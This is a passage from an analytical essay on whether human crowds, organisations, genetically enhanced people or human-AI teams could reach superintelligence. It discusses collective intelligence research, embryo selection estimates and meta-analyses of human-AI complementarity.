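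The crowd's best result was a draw against Magnus Carlsen, which the voters forced by repeating the position three times, TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The coaches, who included a grandmaster, supplied analysis throughout. One of them, Dane Mattson, said the discussion became more organised after a discouraging moment on move 12, with players trying to anticipate moves that might lose the game.

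Neither account of the game mentions a rule about engines. This matters because an ordinary phone can now run a program that plays better than Carlsen. If enough voters had followed one, the draw would not be evidence of what human crowds can do. Many voters apparently weren't following an engine on move five, when 35 per cent chose a move that lost a piece, which any engine would have rejected. That move failed by only 700 votes. Voters may still have used engines later in the game, so the draw is best treated as the most that unaided human voting might have achieved.

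People cast about 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or roughly 16,000 per move, equal to only about 11 per cent of the 143,000 people who took part. The larger number of players also doesn't explain why this crowd did better than the one Anand faced. On the bell-curve model, going from 70,000 people to 143,000 raises the expected skill of the best player by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation.

The crowds scored half a point across the three games. Most of their members would have lost every game against these opponents, so the result shows that organisation can lift a group of amateurs close to the level of the world's best player. But no crowd played far above that level, as a superintelligence should be able to.

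### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use these correlations to calculate a single factor, g, for general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five.

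In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Each group then played draughts against a computer. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, compared with 18 per cent for the next factor. A group's c score correlated with its success at draughts (r = 0.52), but the average intelligence of its members and the intelligence of its cleverest member barely predicted that success.

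The second study, with 152 groups and an architectural design task at the end, had similar results. Groups tended to have a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, and if nobody dominated the conversation.

Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight samples of 857 groups in total and found a correlation of only 0.26 between c and performance on separate tasks. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, so c explained about 7 per cent of the differences in performance, compared with 27 per cent in the original draughts test. They also found that every attempt to reproduce c by Woolley and affiliated researchers had succeeded, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. Around 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the correlations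 reliably, so some of the failures may be due to chance, but chance doesn't easily explain such a clean split.

Researchers also disagree about what c consists of. In *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), 85 students worked in 29 groups, and two factors fitted their scores better than one. The paper also cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' own intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

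The strongest evidence for c, the proposed general factor of collective intelligence, is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Rowe and colleagues object that it included only studies using the team's own test battery, about half of them unpublished, and left out published work that mostly disagreed. The latest meta-analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), has the same numbers of studies, people and groups. Its model is more detailed, dividing collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning under one general factor, but it can't settle whether independent teams would find that factor.

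Even if c were well established, it would not show that groups are superintelligent. It ranks groups of two to five people against each other, and the top group could still be no better than its best member. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the 2021 data showed that how a group collaborates was about twice as important for predicting c as its members' individual skill. That would mean many organisations perform well below what their present staff could achieve. Better management could close that gap, but it wouldn't raise the limit of what those staff could achieve.

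### Whether an organisation could improve itself explosively

An organisation that started below superintelligence might still reach it if each improvement made the next one easier. Benthall thought organisations already improved themselves this way, and the discussion below *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* is mostly about whether he was right.

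Benthall's critics said that an AI could rewrite its own code or build a better successor, whereas a company can't rewrite its employees' brains. Benthall replied that companies change their employees through training, and that many also improve the software they think with. He gave the example of developers who work on the issue tracker they use to organise their work. Another commenter mentioned that the developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, use it to write Eclipse itself. These are feedback loops, so organisations can improve themselves recursively.

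One critic then strengthened the objection by focusing on the size of the return. Suppose each improvement leads to r further improvements of the same size. If r is 0.9, one improvement eventually becomes 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, including the first, and the process fades out. If r is 1.1, the total grows without limit. The critic thought r was well below 1 for companies. The reply was that the economy as a whole has grown exponentially, by a few per cent a year, which it could hardly do if every improvement faded out.

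Steady growth still falls short of Good's intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement is faster than the last. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. Growth at that rate can transform the world over a few centuries, but slowly enough for people to see the change as it happens.

Companies also seem to get less out of each person as they grow. Commenters cited work by the physicist Geoffrey West on how profit per employee falls as companies grow, while cities become more productive per person. Diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion harder but not impossible. One commenter rightly warned against making too much of them, since science had them throughout the twentieth century and still achieved a great deal.

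The harder problem is that an organisation's main parts are people. Training a second engineer to understand a large program takes about as long as training the first, while copying software takes almost no time. Arbital adds that companies that try to redesign how they think are more likely to add bureaucracy than to produce better executives.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) later challenged the AI side of the comparison. He modeled an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and argued that there are important limits on how much such an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. If he is right, an AI would also need more data or hardware, and its advantage over a company would be smaller than his critics supposed, though the company would still not undergo an intelligence explosion.

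History supports the critics here. For centuries, companies have had strong financial reasons to find a method of runaway self-improvement, and none has found one. Benthall suggested that the spread of global capitalism might count as a "corporate singularity". That was a huge change, but it took many generations and involved millions of separate organisations, most of which no longer exist. One commenter said he could think of no way for an organisation to achieve runaway improvement except through AI, and nobody in the exchange offered a convincing alternative.

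### Prediction markets and other attempts to raise the ceiling

The limits described so far apply to organisations as people usually run them, and a better design might do more. The most promising candidate is the internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a product ships on time. A price of 70 cents means that the traders together put the chance at about 70 per cent. An engineer who knows the product will be late can make money by selling, which corrects the forecast without the engineer having to confront a manager.

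A market like this could make a company's beliefs much more accurate. Arbital acknowledges that the very few companies with busy, well-funded internal markets might be epistemically efficient in some areas, meaning that nobody could predict their errors. It suggests that most companies avoid such markets because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. That is a plausible guess, and if it is correct, the obstacle is office politics, which a determined company could overcome.

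Forecasting is only part of intelligence, however. A company can use a market to predict which of two plans would raise its share price more, but someone has to come up with the plans first. A commenter on the AI Impacts article gave the example of a thorium reactor. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get a reactor design that no human could improve. Markets also work only for questions that events will settle fairly soon, which excludes many of the most important decisions.

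Other designs get more out of ordinary people in different ways. Weyl's example was kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they can improve their own step. A fast-food chain's written procedures mainly prevent bad results, allowing staff who could never have worked out how to run a restaurant to produce an acceptable hamburger. Krush's tree of variations let thousands of amateurs contribute to one analysis without repeating each other's work. None of these designs has produced ideas that the best humans couldn't have had or understood.

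One of Benthall's commenters thought that a superintelligent corporation would have to contain either superintelligent computers or superintelligent people, because the intelligence of its parts limits the intelligence of the whole. He expected computers, because they would be easier to make. In either case, the corporation's superintelligence would come from another route, AI or enhanced humans. Filling institutions with cleverer people would change how they work the least.

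## Estimating how far biology can raise human intelligence

Cleverer members would raise the limit on what an institution can achieve, and the most powerful biological ways to produce them act on DNA before birth. Thousands of genetic variants, places in the genome where people's DNA differs, each shift intelligence by a tiny amount. Researchers can estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, then add them up into a polygenic score, which predicts a person's intelligence from their DNA. Parents can already use such scores to choose among embryos. In future, laboratories might also breed high-scoring embryos with each other or edit the variants directly.

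### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them and let the embryos grow for a few days. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The clinic then transfers the top-scoring embryo to the womb and, if that one fails, tries the next-highest. Selection does not change an embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

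The expected gain is E(n) × σ.

- **E(n)** is how far the best of n embryos ranks above the average one, in standard deviations. It is the same quantity that limits a crowd choosing its best idea.
- **σ** is the spread in IQ among sibling embryos that the score can see.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that σ is 7.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls this conservative because the full spread of IQ among siblings is between 7 and 11 points. But a score captures only part of that spread. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so σ = 15 × r × √½, where r measures how well the score predicts which of two siblings is cleverer. For σ to reach 7.5, r must be 0.71, so the score must explain half of all variation in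 intelligence, which no existing score comes close to doing.

The best published accuracy comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. They tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and on 736 pairs of American children aged nine or ten. Pooling the two samples gave an r of about 0.45, which makes σ about 4.75 points.

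| Embryos | E(n) | Gain in IQ points, σ = 7.5 (2014 assumption) | Gain in IQ points, σ = 4.75 (2026 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 |

Every gain is more than a third smaller than in the 2014 table. Nucleus Genomics, a rival company, gets almost the same result from its own score, about 7.2 points for the best of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* warns against confusing this with the company's larger figure of 14.3 points, the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest.

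Better scores would help only a little. The Herasight paper cites whole-genome analyses in which common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. Selecting among ten embryos with a score that captured the full 40 per cent would add about 10 points, three more than with today's scores.

Selecting from more embryos doesn't help much either. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post by an enthusiast for genetic enhancement, estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from 10 embryos but only 11.5 from 200, and concludes that nobody will make "superbabies" by adding embryos.

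Actual patients would gain less than the table suggests. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis with data from 2016 and 2017, the median IVF patient has around five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best polygenic score of 2016, the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos was about 3 IQ points, but it fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points when modelled for two real groups of patients. Scores are now about two and a half times as strong, so the same patients might gain between one and two points.

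### Why the scores might mislead

Well-off parents pass on advantages as well as genes, so a careless study can mistake the effect of money or schooling for the effect of a genetic variant. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies made this mistake, and that comparing siblings avoids it. Siblings share a home, and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one gets. Herasight's score kept about 88 per cent of its strength in the British sibling comparison, so most of the effect it measures seems to come from the child's own DNA.

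A geneticist's blog post, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, is more pessimistic. It estimates that choosing among ten embryos with any score based on common variants could add at most about 6 points, because a large sibling study found that such variants explained only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ scores. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Herasight's uncorrected r in the British sample was 0.355, which is 12.6 per cent of the variation and gives a gain of 5.8 points. The company then corrected for the unreliability of the test, a 13-question quiz on which people's results vary from one sitting to the next. That correction is reasonable, since an embryo's DNA affects the child's ability and not their luck on the day, but the size of the estimated gain depends on it.

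Other results are harder to explain. The Infinitesimal describes an analysis of UK Biobank in which the variants' direct effects on a person's intelligence had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Taken at face value, this would mean that variants that directly raise a child's intelligence also tend to make the family environment less helpful. The researchers suspected a bias in who volunteers for such studies, but simulating a strong bias of this kind reproduced less than half of the correlation. Something in these data is distorting the estimates, and nobody has identified what it is.

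More data from siblings would help, and the data exist. Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, discusses a new study of 14 traits, from height to handedness, in 500,000 sibling pairs. The study leaves out cognitive ability and education because of "ethical restrictions". Turkheimer, a psychologist, attributes these restrictions to the genetics company that supplied the data and considers them foolish. Herasight keeps its algorithm secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and check its accuracy.

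The scores also work less well for people of non-European ancestry. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept about two-thirds of its strength among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, although the second group had only 136 members. If the loss is similar within families, an African American couple choosing among ten embryos would gain a little under 5 points instead of 7.3.

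### Breeding many generations in a laboratory

Repeated selection, or iterated embryo selection, would get round the plateau by starting each round from the winners of the one before. The EA Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* traces the idea in its current form to Carl Shulman in 2009. It would work like this:

1. A laboratory scores a batch of embryos and keeps the best.
2. It takes stem cells from those embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
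3. It fertilises the new eggs with the new sperm to make another batch.
4. It repeats the cycle as often as it likes, and parents have children only from the last batch.

Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years or more for ten ordinary human generations. Repeated selection also achieves more with fewer embryos. Picking the best of 1,000 in one round adds 15.4 points with the 2026 score. Three rounds of picking the best of ten add up to 22 points and need only 70 embryos: four families of ten in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. Each round works because crossing two embryos reshuffles their variants, so the next batch again contains better and worse combinations.

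The drawback is that the method needs many donors. Three rounds need eight donors if relatives are never crossed, and each further round doubles the number. Ten rounds would need 1,024 donors and about 10,000 embryos, for a gain of at most 73 points. The resulting child would get about a thousandth of their DNA from each donor, so they would hardly be related to the couple raising them. A laboratory could use fewer donors, but then the embryos would be more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. It could also cross the final embryo with one parent's cells, which would make the child closely related to that parent but halve the gain.

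Seventy-three points is an upper limit, because later rounds of selection would add less than early ones. Once every embryo carries the better variant at a given place in the genome, selection can add nothing more there. The score would also become less accurate, because many of its variants are only markers near the DNA that affects intelligence, and each reshuffling of the genome separates some markers from that DNA.

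### Editing the variants directly

Gene editing doesn't depend on having many embryos, because the laboratory changes the DNA itself with a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts or rewrites it at a chosen place. But each change has very little effect on intelligence.

A simplified model shows roughly how many genetic edits a given gain in IQ would take. Suppose that 10,000 variants explain 40 per cent of the variation in intelligence, that all have equal effects, and that the better version of each is as common as the worse one. Each person carries two copies of each variant, 20,000 in all, of which an average of 10,000 are the better version. The number of better copies varies between people with a standard deviation of about 71, which corresponds to 9.5 IQ points (√0.4 × 15), so each better copy adds about 0.13 of a point. Gaining 13 points would therefore take about 100 edits, and gaining 100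 points would take about 750. Some real variants have larger effects, and editors would start with those, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

With so many edits, each one would have to be extremely safe. If each had a one in a thousand chance of doing serious damage, 750 of them would seriously damage about half of all embryos. Editors also need to know which variant causes the effect. Selection can use a marker that is usually inherited with the causal variant, but editing the marker would achieve nothing.

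A laboratory that built whole chromosomes from scratch could set every variant to the version that looks best, without editing one place at a time. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that this would cost between $30 million and $1 billion and that the technology was at least ten years away, possibly decades.

### Minds beyond any yet born

The same model shows why some writers expect biology to produce people far cleverer than anyone in history. The genetically luckiest of eight billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, with roughly 450 more good copies than the average person. That person would have about 10,450 of the 20,000 good copies and the worse version in the other 9,550 places, so chance alone never produces anything close to the best combination. Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book that with fully developed genetic technology, the average new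 child might be smarter than any human yet born.

This would take a gain of nearly 100 points, since someone 6.4 standard deviations above average has an IQ of about 196. At 7.3 points a round, repeated selection would need about 13 rounds, even if later rounds worked as well as the early ones. With the 2014 assumption, it would need about eight.

The argument assumes that the variants' effects add up, and in the ordinary range they mostly do. Nobody has evidence about what happens far outside that range. Thirteen rounds would push the polygenic score about 14 standard deviations above average, while almost everyone in the studies behind the score is within four. Effects that add up among ordinary people could fade once a brain reaches some other limit, such as its energy supply or the size of a skull that can pass through the birth canal. Plant and animal breeders have taken traits well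 beyond their original range, which supports the argument, though the animals have often become less healthy or less fertile as a result.

Those drawbacks arise because one variant often affects several traits. The evidence is mildly reassuring for small changes. The Herasight researchers compared their score with 20 psychological traits in children and found mostly good associations, such as fewer attention problems, and no sign of more autistic traits. They also looked at 19 diseases among British siblings, and most of the associations pointed towards better health. But a variant that is harmless in today's combinations could be harmful when thousands of others have changed too, and researchers could find out only after children with those changes were born.

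IQ stops being informative at scores this high. An IQ score is a rank converted to a number. A score of 145 means that someone did better than all but about one person in 740, and test-makers can calibrate a test at that level because a sample of 2,000 people will contain two or three who reach it. The same sample will probably contain nobody above 160. An IQ of 200 corresponds to a rank of one in about 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people now alive, so no test could be calibrated there. A "gain of 100 points" is therefore a distance along a statistical model, from which we can infer very little about what the person could do. They might solve problems that nobody else can, or they might be quicker than other brilliant people but get stuck on the same problems.

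### What laboratories and clinics could do in 2026

Embryo screening for intelligence is on sale in the United States. Nucleus launched its service in June 2025. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits such as height and intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use, and it considers selecting for traits like intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, told Nucleus to change or drop some of its claims because the company had not shown that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus plans to appeal.

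Many members of the public are less reluctant than the doctors. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

Repeated selection is not yet possible because nobody can reliably make mature human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016, and the resulting pups were healthy and had healthy pups of their own. The American start-up Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into miniature ovaries containing early human eggs, but it has not yet grown those eggs to maturity. Work on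 sperm is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes work at the University of Pennsylvania in which human cells transplanted into mice became early sperm-forming cells but did not mature fully. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) covers claims of laboratory-made human sperm and unresolved safety questions.

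Another method uses the technique that produced Dolly the sheep, moving the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus has been removed. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) reports preliminary work in which researchers made human eggs this way and could fertilise them. This might help infertile women, but it does little for selection on a large scale because each egg made uses up a donated one.

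Editing an embryo in hundreds of places is further away. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once may take "quite a few years". His company sells embryo tests, an alternative to editing, but independent researchers face the same technical barriers. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, targeted a single gene and went to prison for it. Many countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Critics also worry about who would benefit. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families already buy a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

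Editing adults' genes is legal as medicine, and doctors use it against a few diseases. For sickle-cell disease, they take out blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. They can't do this with a brain, so the editing tool would have to reach billions of neurons inside the skull. Many of the genetic variants linked to intelligence also probably have most of their effect while the brain is forming.

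Drugs have the advantage of working on adults, but their effects are small. Stimulants mainly help people stay awake and pay attention. One independent researcher thought creatine, a common food supplement, might add 3 IQ points in healthy people, which would be a good result for a pill. The large gains come from correcting deficiencies. Severe iodine deficiency in early life lowers a child's IQ by about 12 points on average, and iodised salt prevents it cheaply, but people who already get enough iodine gain nothing from more. This is what we would expect from evolution, since natural selection would probably already have produced any small chemical change that made every brain much better without drawbacks.

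### Which tests enhanced people could pass

A person selected from ten embryos would not pass any of the tests for superintelligence. The gain of seven IQ points is about half a standard deviation, and the parents could have had the same child without selection.

A large cohort of such people would matter more than any one of them. If a million couples of average intelligence each had the best of ten embryos, the number of children with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 4,700, and the number above 160 from about 30 to about 140. A country with several times as many exceptional scientists could expect faster progress once they grew up. But they would be the same kind of exceptional people who exist now, so the cohort would be a stronger version of today's institutions and would fail the same tests. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected selection alone to have a significant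 but probably not drastic effect over 50 years.

Repeated selection or mass editing, if either worked as the additive argument predicts, could produce a person more intelligent than anyone alive today. That person might meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence if it covered humans, but would struggle to meet Bostrom's, which requires great superiority in practically every field. Social skill and wisdom are only loosely related to IQ, and learning even fifty fields at two years each would take a century. The person would also have habits and blind spots that other people could notice, so they wouldn't be efficient in Yudkowsky's sense. Working alone for one year, they would also struggle to match what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten.

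A cohort of 100,000 such people is the only biological candidate with a real chance in that contest. In one year it would put in as many person-years as 10,000 experts do in ten, and each member would be cleverer than any of those experts. It would probably win wherever the work divides well or depends on an idea that ordinary experts would miss. Like a large state, it would be weak on long chains of reasoning, although cleverer people may waste less time on dead ends. Its members would also tend to make the same mistakes, because children of the same breeding programme would be more closely related than most people and probably educated alike. The cohort might therefore achieve less than its members' individual abilities suggest.

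## Testing what people add when joined to machines

Genetically enhanced children would take decades to grow up, but people can already extend their abilities by working with AI. People usually judge a human-machine team by its joint output, which can be excellent even if the humans contribute nothing. Someone who copies down a calculator's answers will get every sum right. So a team is a separate route to superintelligence only if it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Li and colleagues set the same condition for groups of AI agents, requiring a group to outperform its best member.

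*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls this complementarity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it synergy, and distinguishes it from augmentation, in which a person works better with AI than without it. Most of the positive results for human-machine teams show augmentation, which can occur even when the AI would have done better alone.

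### When a second opinion makes things worse

Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and a person reviews every answer. If the reviewer corrects 20 per cent of the AI's errors but also changes 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, the review fixes 10 answers and makes 19 right answers wrong. The team ends up with 941 right answers, so its accuracy is 94.1 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the AI alone.

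This reviewer is ten times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but still lowers the team's accuracy because the AI gives 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones. In general, if the AI's accuracy is p, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors and spoils a fraction s of its right answers, the team's accuracy is p + c(1 − p) − sp. Reviewing helps only when c/s is greater than p/(1 − p).

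| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy with the same reviewer | Highest spoiling rate at which reviewing does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 5% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 97.2% | 0.2% |

The same person starts to make the results worse once the AI's accuracy passes about 91 per cent. A reviewer can avoid this by changing an answer only when they can prove it is wrong. That is realistic in arithmetic or programming, where people can check a suspected error, but much harder in medicine or business strategy, where they often have only a hunch.

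### How people limit the speed of a team

Checking also takes time. If people still have to do a share h of the original working time themselves, and a machine speeds up everything else by a factor of k, the whole job goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/k) times as fast. A formula of the same form describes the limit on how much a company benefits from adding staff.

| Human share of the original work | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
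|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

With a human share, h, of 10 per cent and a machine that is 100 times faster, the job takes 10.9 per cent of the original time. People's work takes up 92 per cent of that, leaving the machine idle for most of the project. Letting both work at once would help a little, but the speed-up could still never exceed 1/h.

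This is a serious handicap in the contest that Genewein and colleagues proposed, where a superintelligence gets only about a tenth of the experts' time. If people still did the work that takes up a tenth of the group's time, the team could approach a tenfold speed-up but never exceed it, however fast its machines were. More careful reviewing improves c and s but makes the handicap worse because it increases h.

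### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Six games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the computers having cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

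From 2005, online tournaments allowed teams to combine any number of people and programs. Organisers called this freestyle chess, a name later given to the shuffled game Carlsen played against the crowd. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than skill at chess.

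The amateurs can't have added much chess skill by that tournament's standards. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human's job was usually to decide which program to follow when two of them disagreed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes a series of these tournaments in which each side had 60 to 90 minutes plus 15 or 30 seconds a move, which left little time to decide. Chess programs later became so strong that choosing between them no longer helped. The choice became useful again when new programs appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by then another program was making it instead of a human.

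Some people think humans still contribute to correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program. The LessWrong post *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests, with low confidence, that they help by telling the computer which openings to analyse deeply. The best of these openings look ordinary after a quick analysis but advantageous after a long one. This is plausible, since there are far too many openings for any computer to examine them all.

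However, it is hard to tell from game results how much the players add. In the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, 119 of 136 games ended in draws, according to figures quoted on Slashdot, where one reader attributed most of the few losses to human error. When nearly every game is a draw, a player may prepare cleverly and still almost never win. A better test would match these players and their programs against the same programs running without human direction.

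Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years. In chess it seems to have lasted 10 to 20. It may last longer in other fields, because chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times and every game has a clear result.

### What experiments with human-machine teams found

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on teams doing other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large summary, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI systems older than today's chatbots. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two members working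 alone.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies which member was stronger as the decisive factor in the 2024 data. The team beat its best member by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The likely explanation, as in the worked example, is that a weaker partner has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and lost to their better member by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, an average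 team score would beat only about 36 per cent of the better member's scores.

The gap looks wider than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and the rest can't show whether the people added anything. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because a team has to beat the higher of its two members' scores, which may be partly luck. This matters most when the two members are about equally good, so it is unlikely to explain losses where the AI is far ahead. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take a long time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it are well behind current ones.

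Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94 per cent of the variation among the 171 results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance, so some ways of working together may succeed even though most fail. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this is only a correlation. The pattern fits the arithmetic, because a person working on a separate part cannot spoil the AI's right answers.

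*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (February 2026) reports an experiment in which a different arrangement succeeded. A standard algorithm recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the model with the algorithm. The gain is very unlikely to be due to which people took part, but the experiment used only three stock-keeping problems, so it is less clear that teams would also win on others.

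*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a larger effect, with people scoring 16 to 24 percentage points higher when they worked with AI. Its title is misleading by the definition used here, since the study measures synergy against the person alone. But people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, which is good evidence for teams because the pair must have outperformed both members on those questions. The same pairs could still score lower than the AI over a whole test if they got other questions wrong that the AI would have answered correctly alone.

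People may add more when they can converse with the AI. In a second dataset, in which the AI gave advice and the person couldn't reply, teams gained nothing where the AI was wrong. One model in the main experiment was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and it is uncertain how much people could add to the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Where people still know better

Recent tests of those stronger models point in opposite directions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions, so a physicist who changed them to match those solutions would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

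*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgement instead. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and judged which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

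With only 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about five points in either direction. The best model's 60 per cent is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, while the 17-point gap to humans is probably real. These models are more likely to be poor at this kind of judgement than to be better at it than the experts. The test measures agreement with experts, so a better judge would also lose marks, but it should still agree with them much more than half the time unless their choices are close to random. The November results suggest that getting better at calculation doesn't automatically improve this kind of judgement.

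So the best division of labour in late 2026 might be for people to choose which ideas to pursue and for AI to work them out. Having both vote on the ideas would not help. Suppose one judge is right 77 per cent of the time, the other 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the first is right more than twice as often as the second (0.77 × 0.40 against 0.23 × 0.60), so it is best to always follow the first. The weaker judge can contribute only by giving reasons or by saying how confident it is in each case.

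A little good human judgement can make an AI's research much faster. If 5 per cent of research directions produce useful results, an AI choosing at random would have to try 20 on average to find one that does. If a person's shortlist raised the share to 20 per cent, the AI would need only five tries, and the research would go about four times as fast for very little human time. The advantage would last until the AI could draw up an equally good shortlist.

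### What brain implants can do in 2026

Some people hope to make the partnership much closer by connecting AI directly to the brain. A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons, and software turns the recording into words or cursor movements. Each electrode picks up only nearby neurons, and the signal is noisy. Averaging the signals from more electrodes reduces the noise, just as averaging more guesses reduces error. If the electrodes' errors are independent, using four times as many halves the noise in the average.

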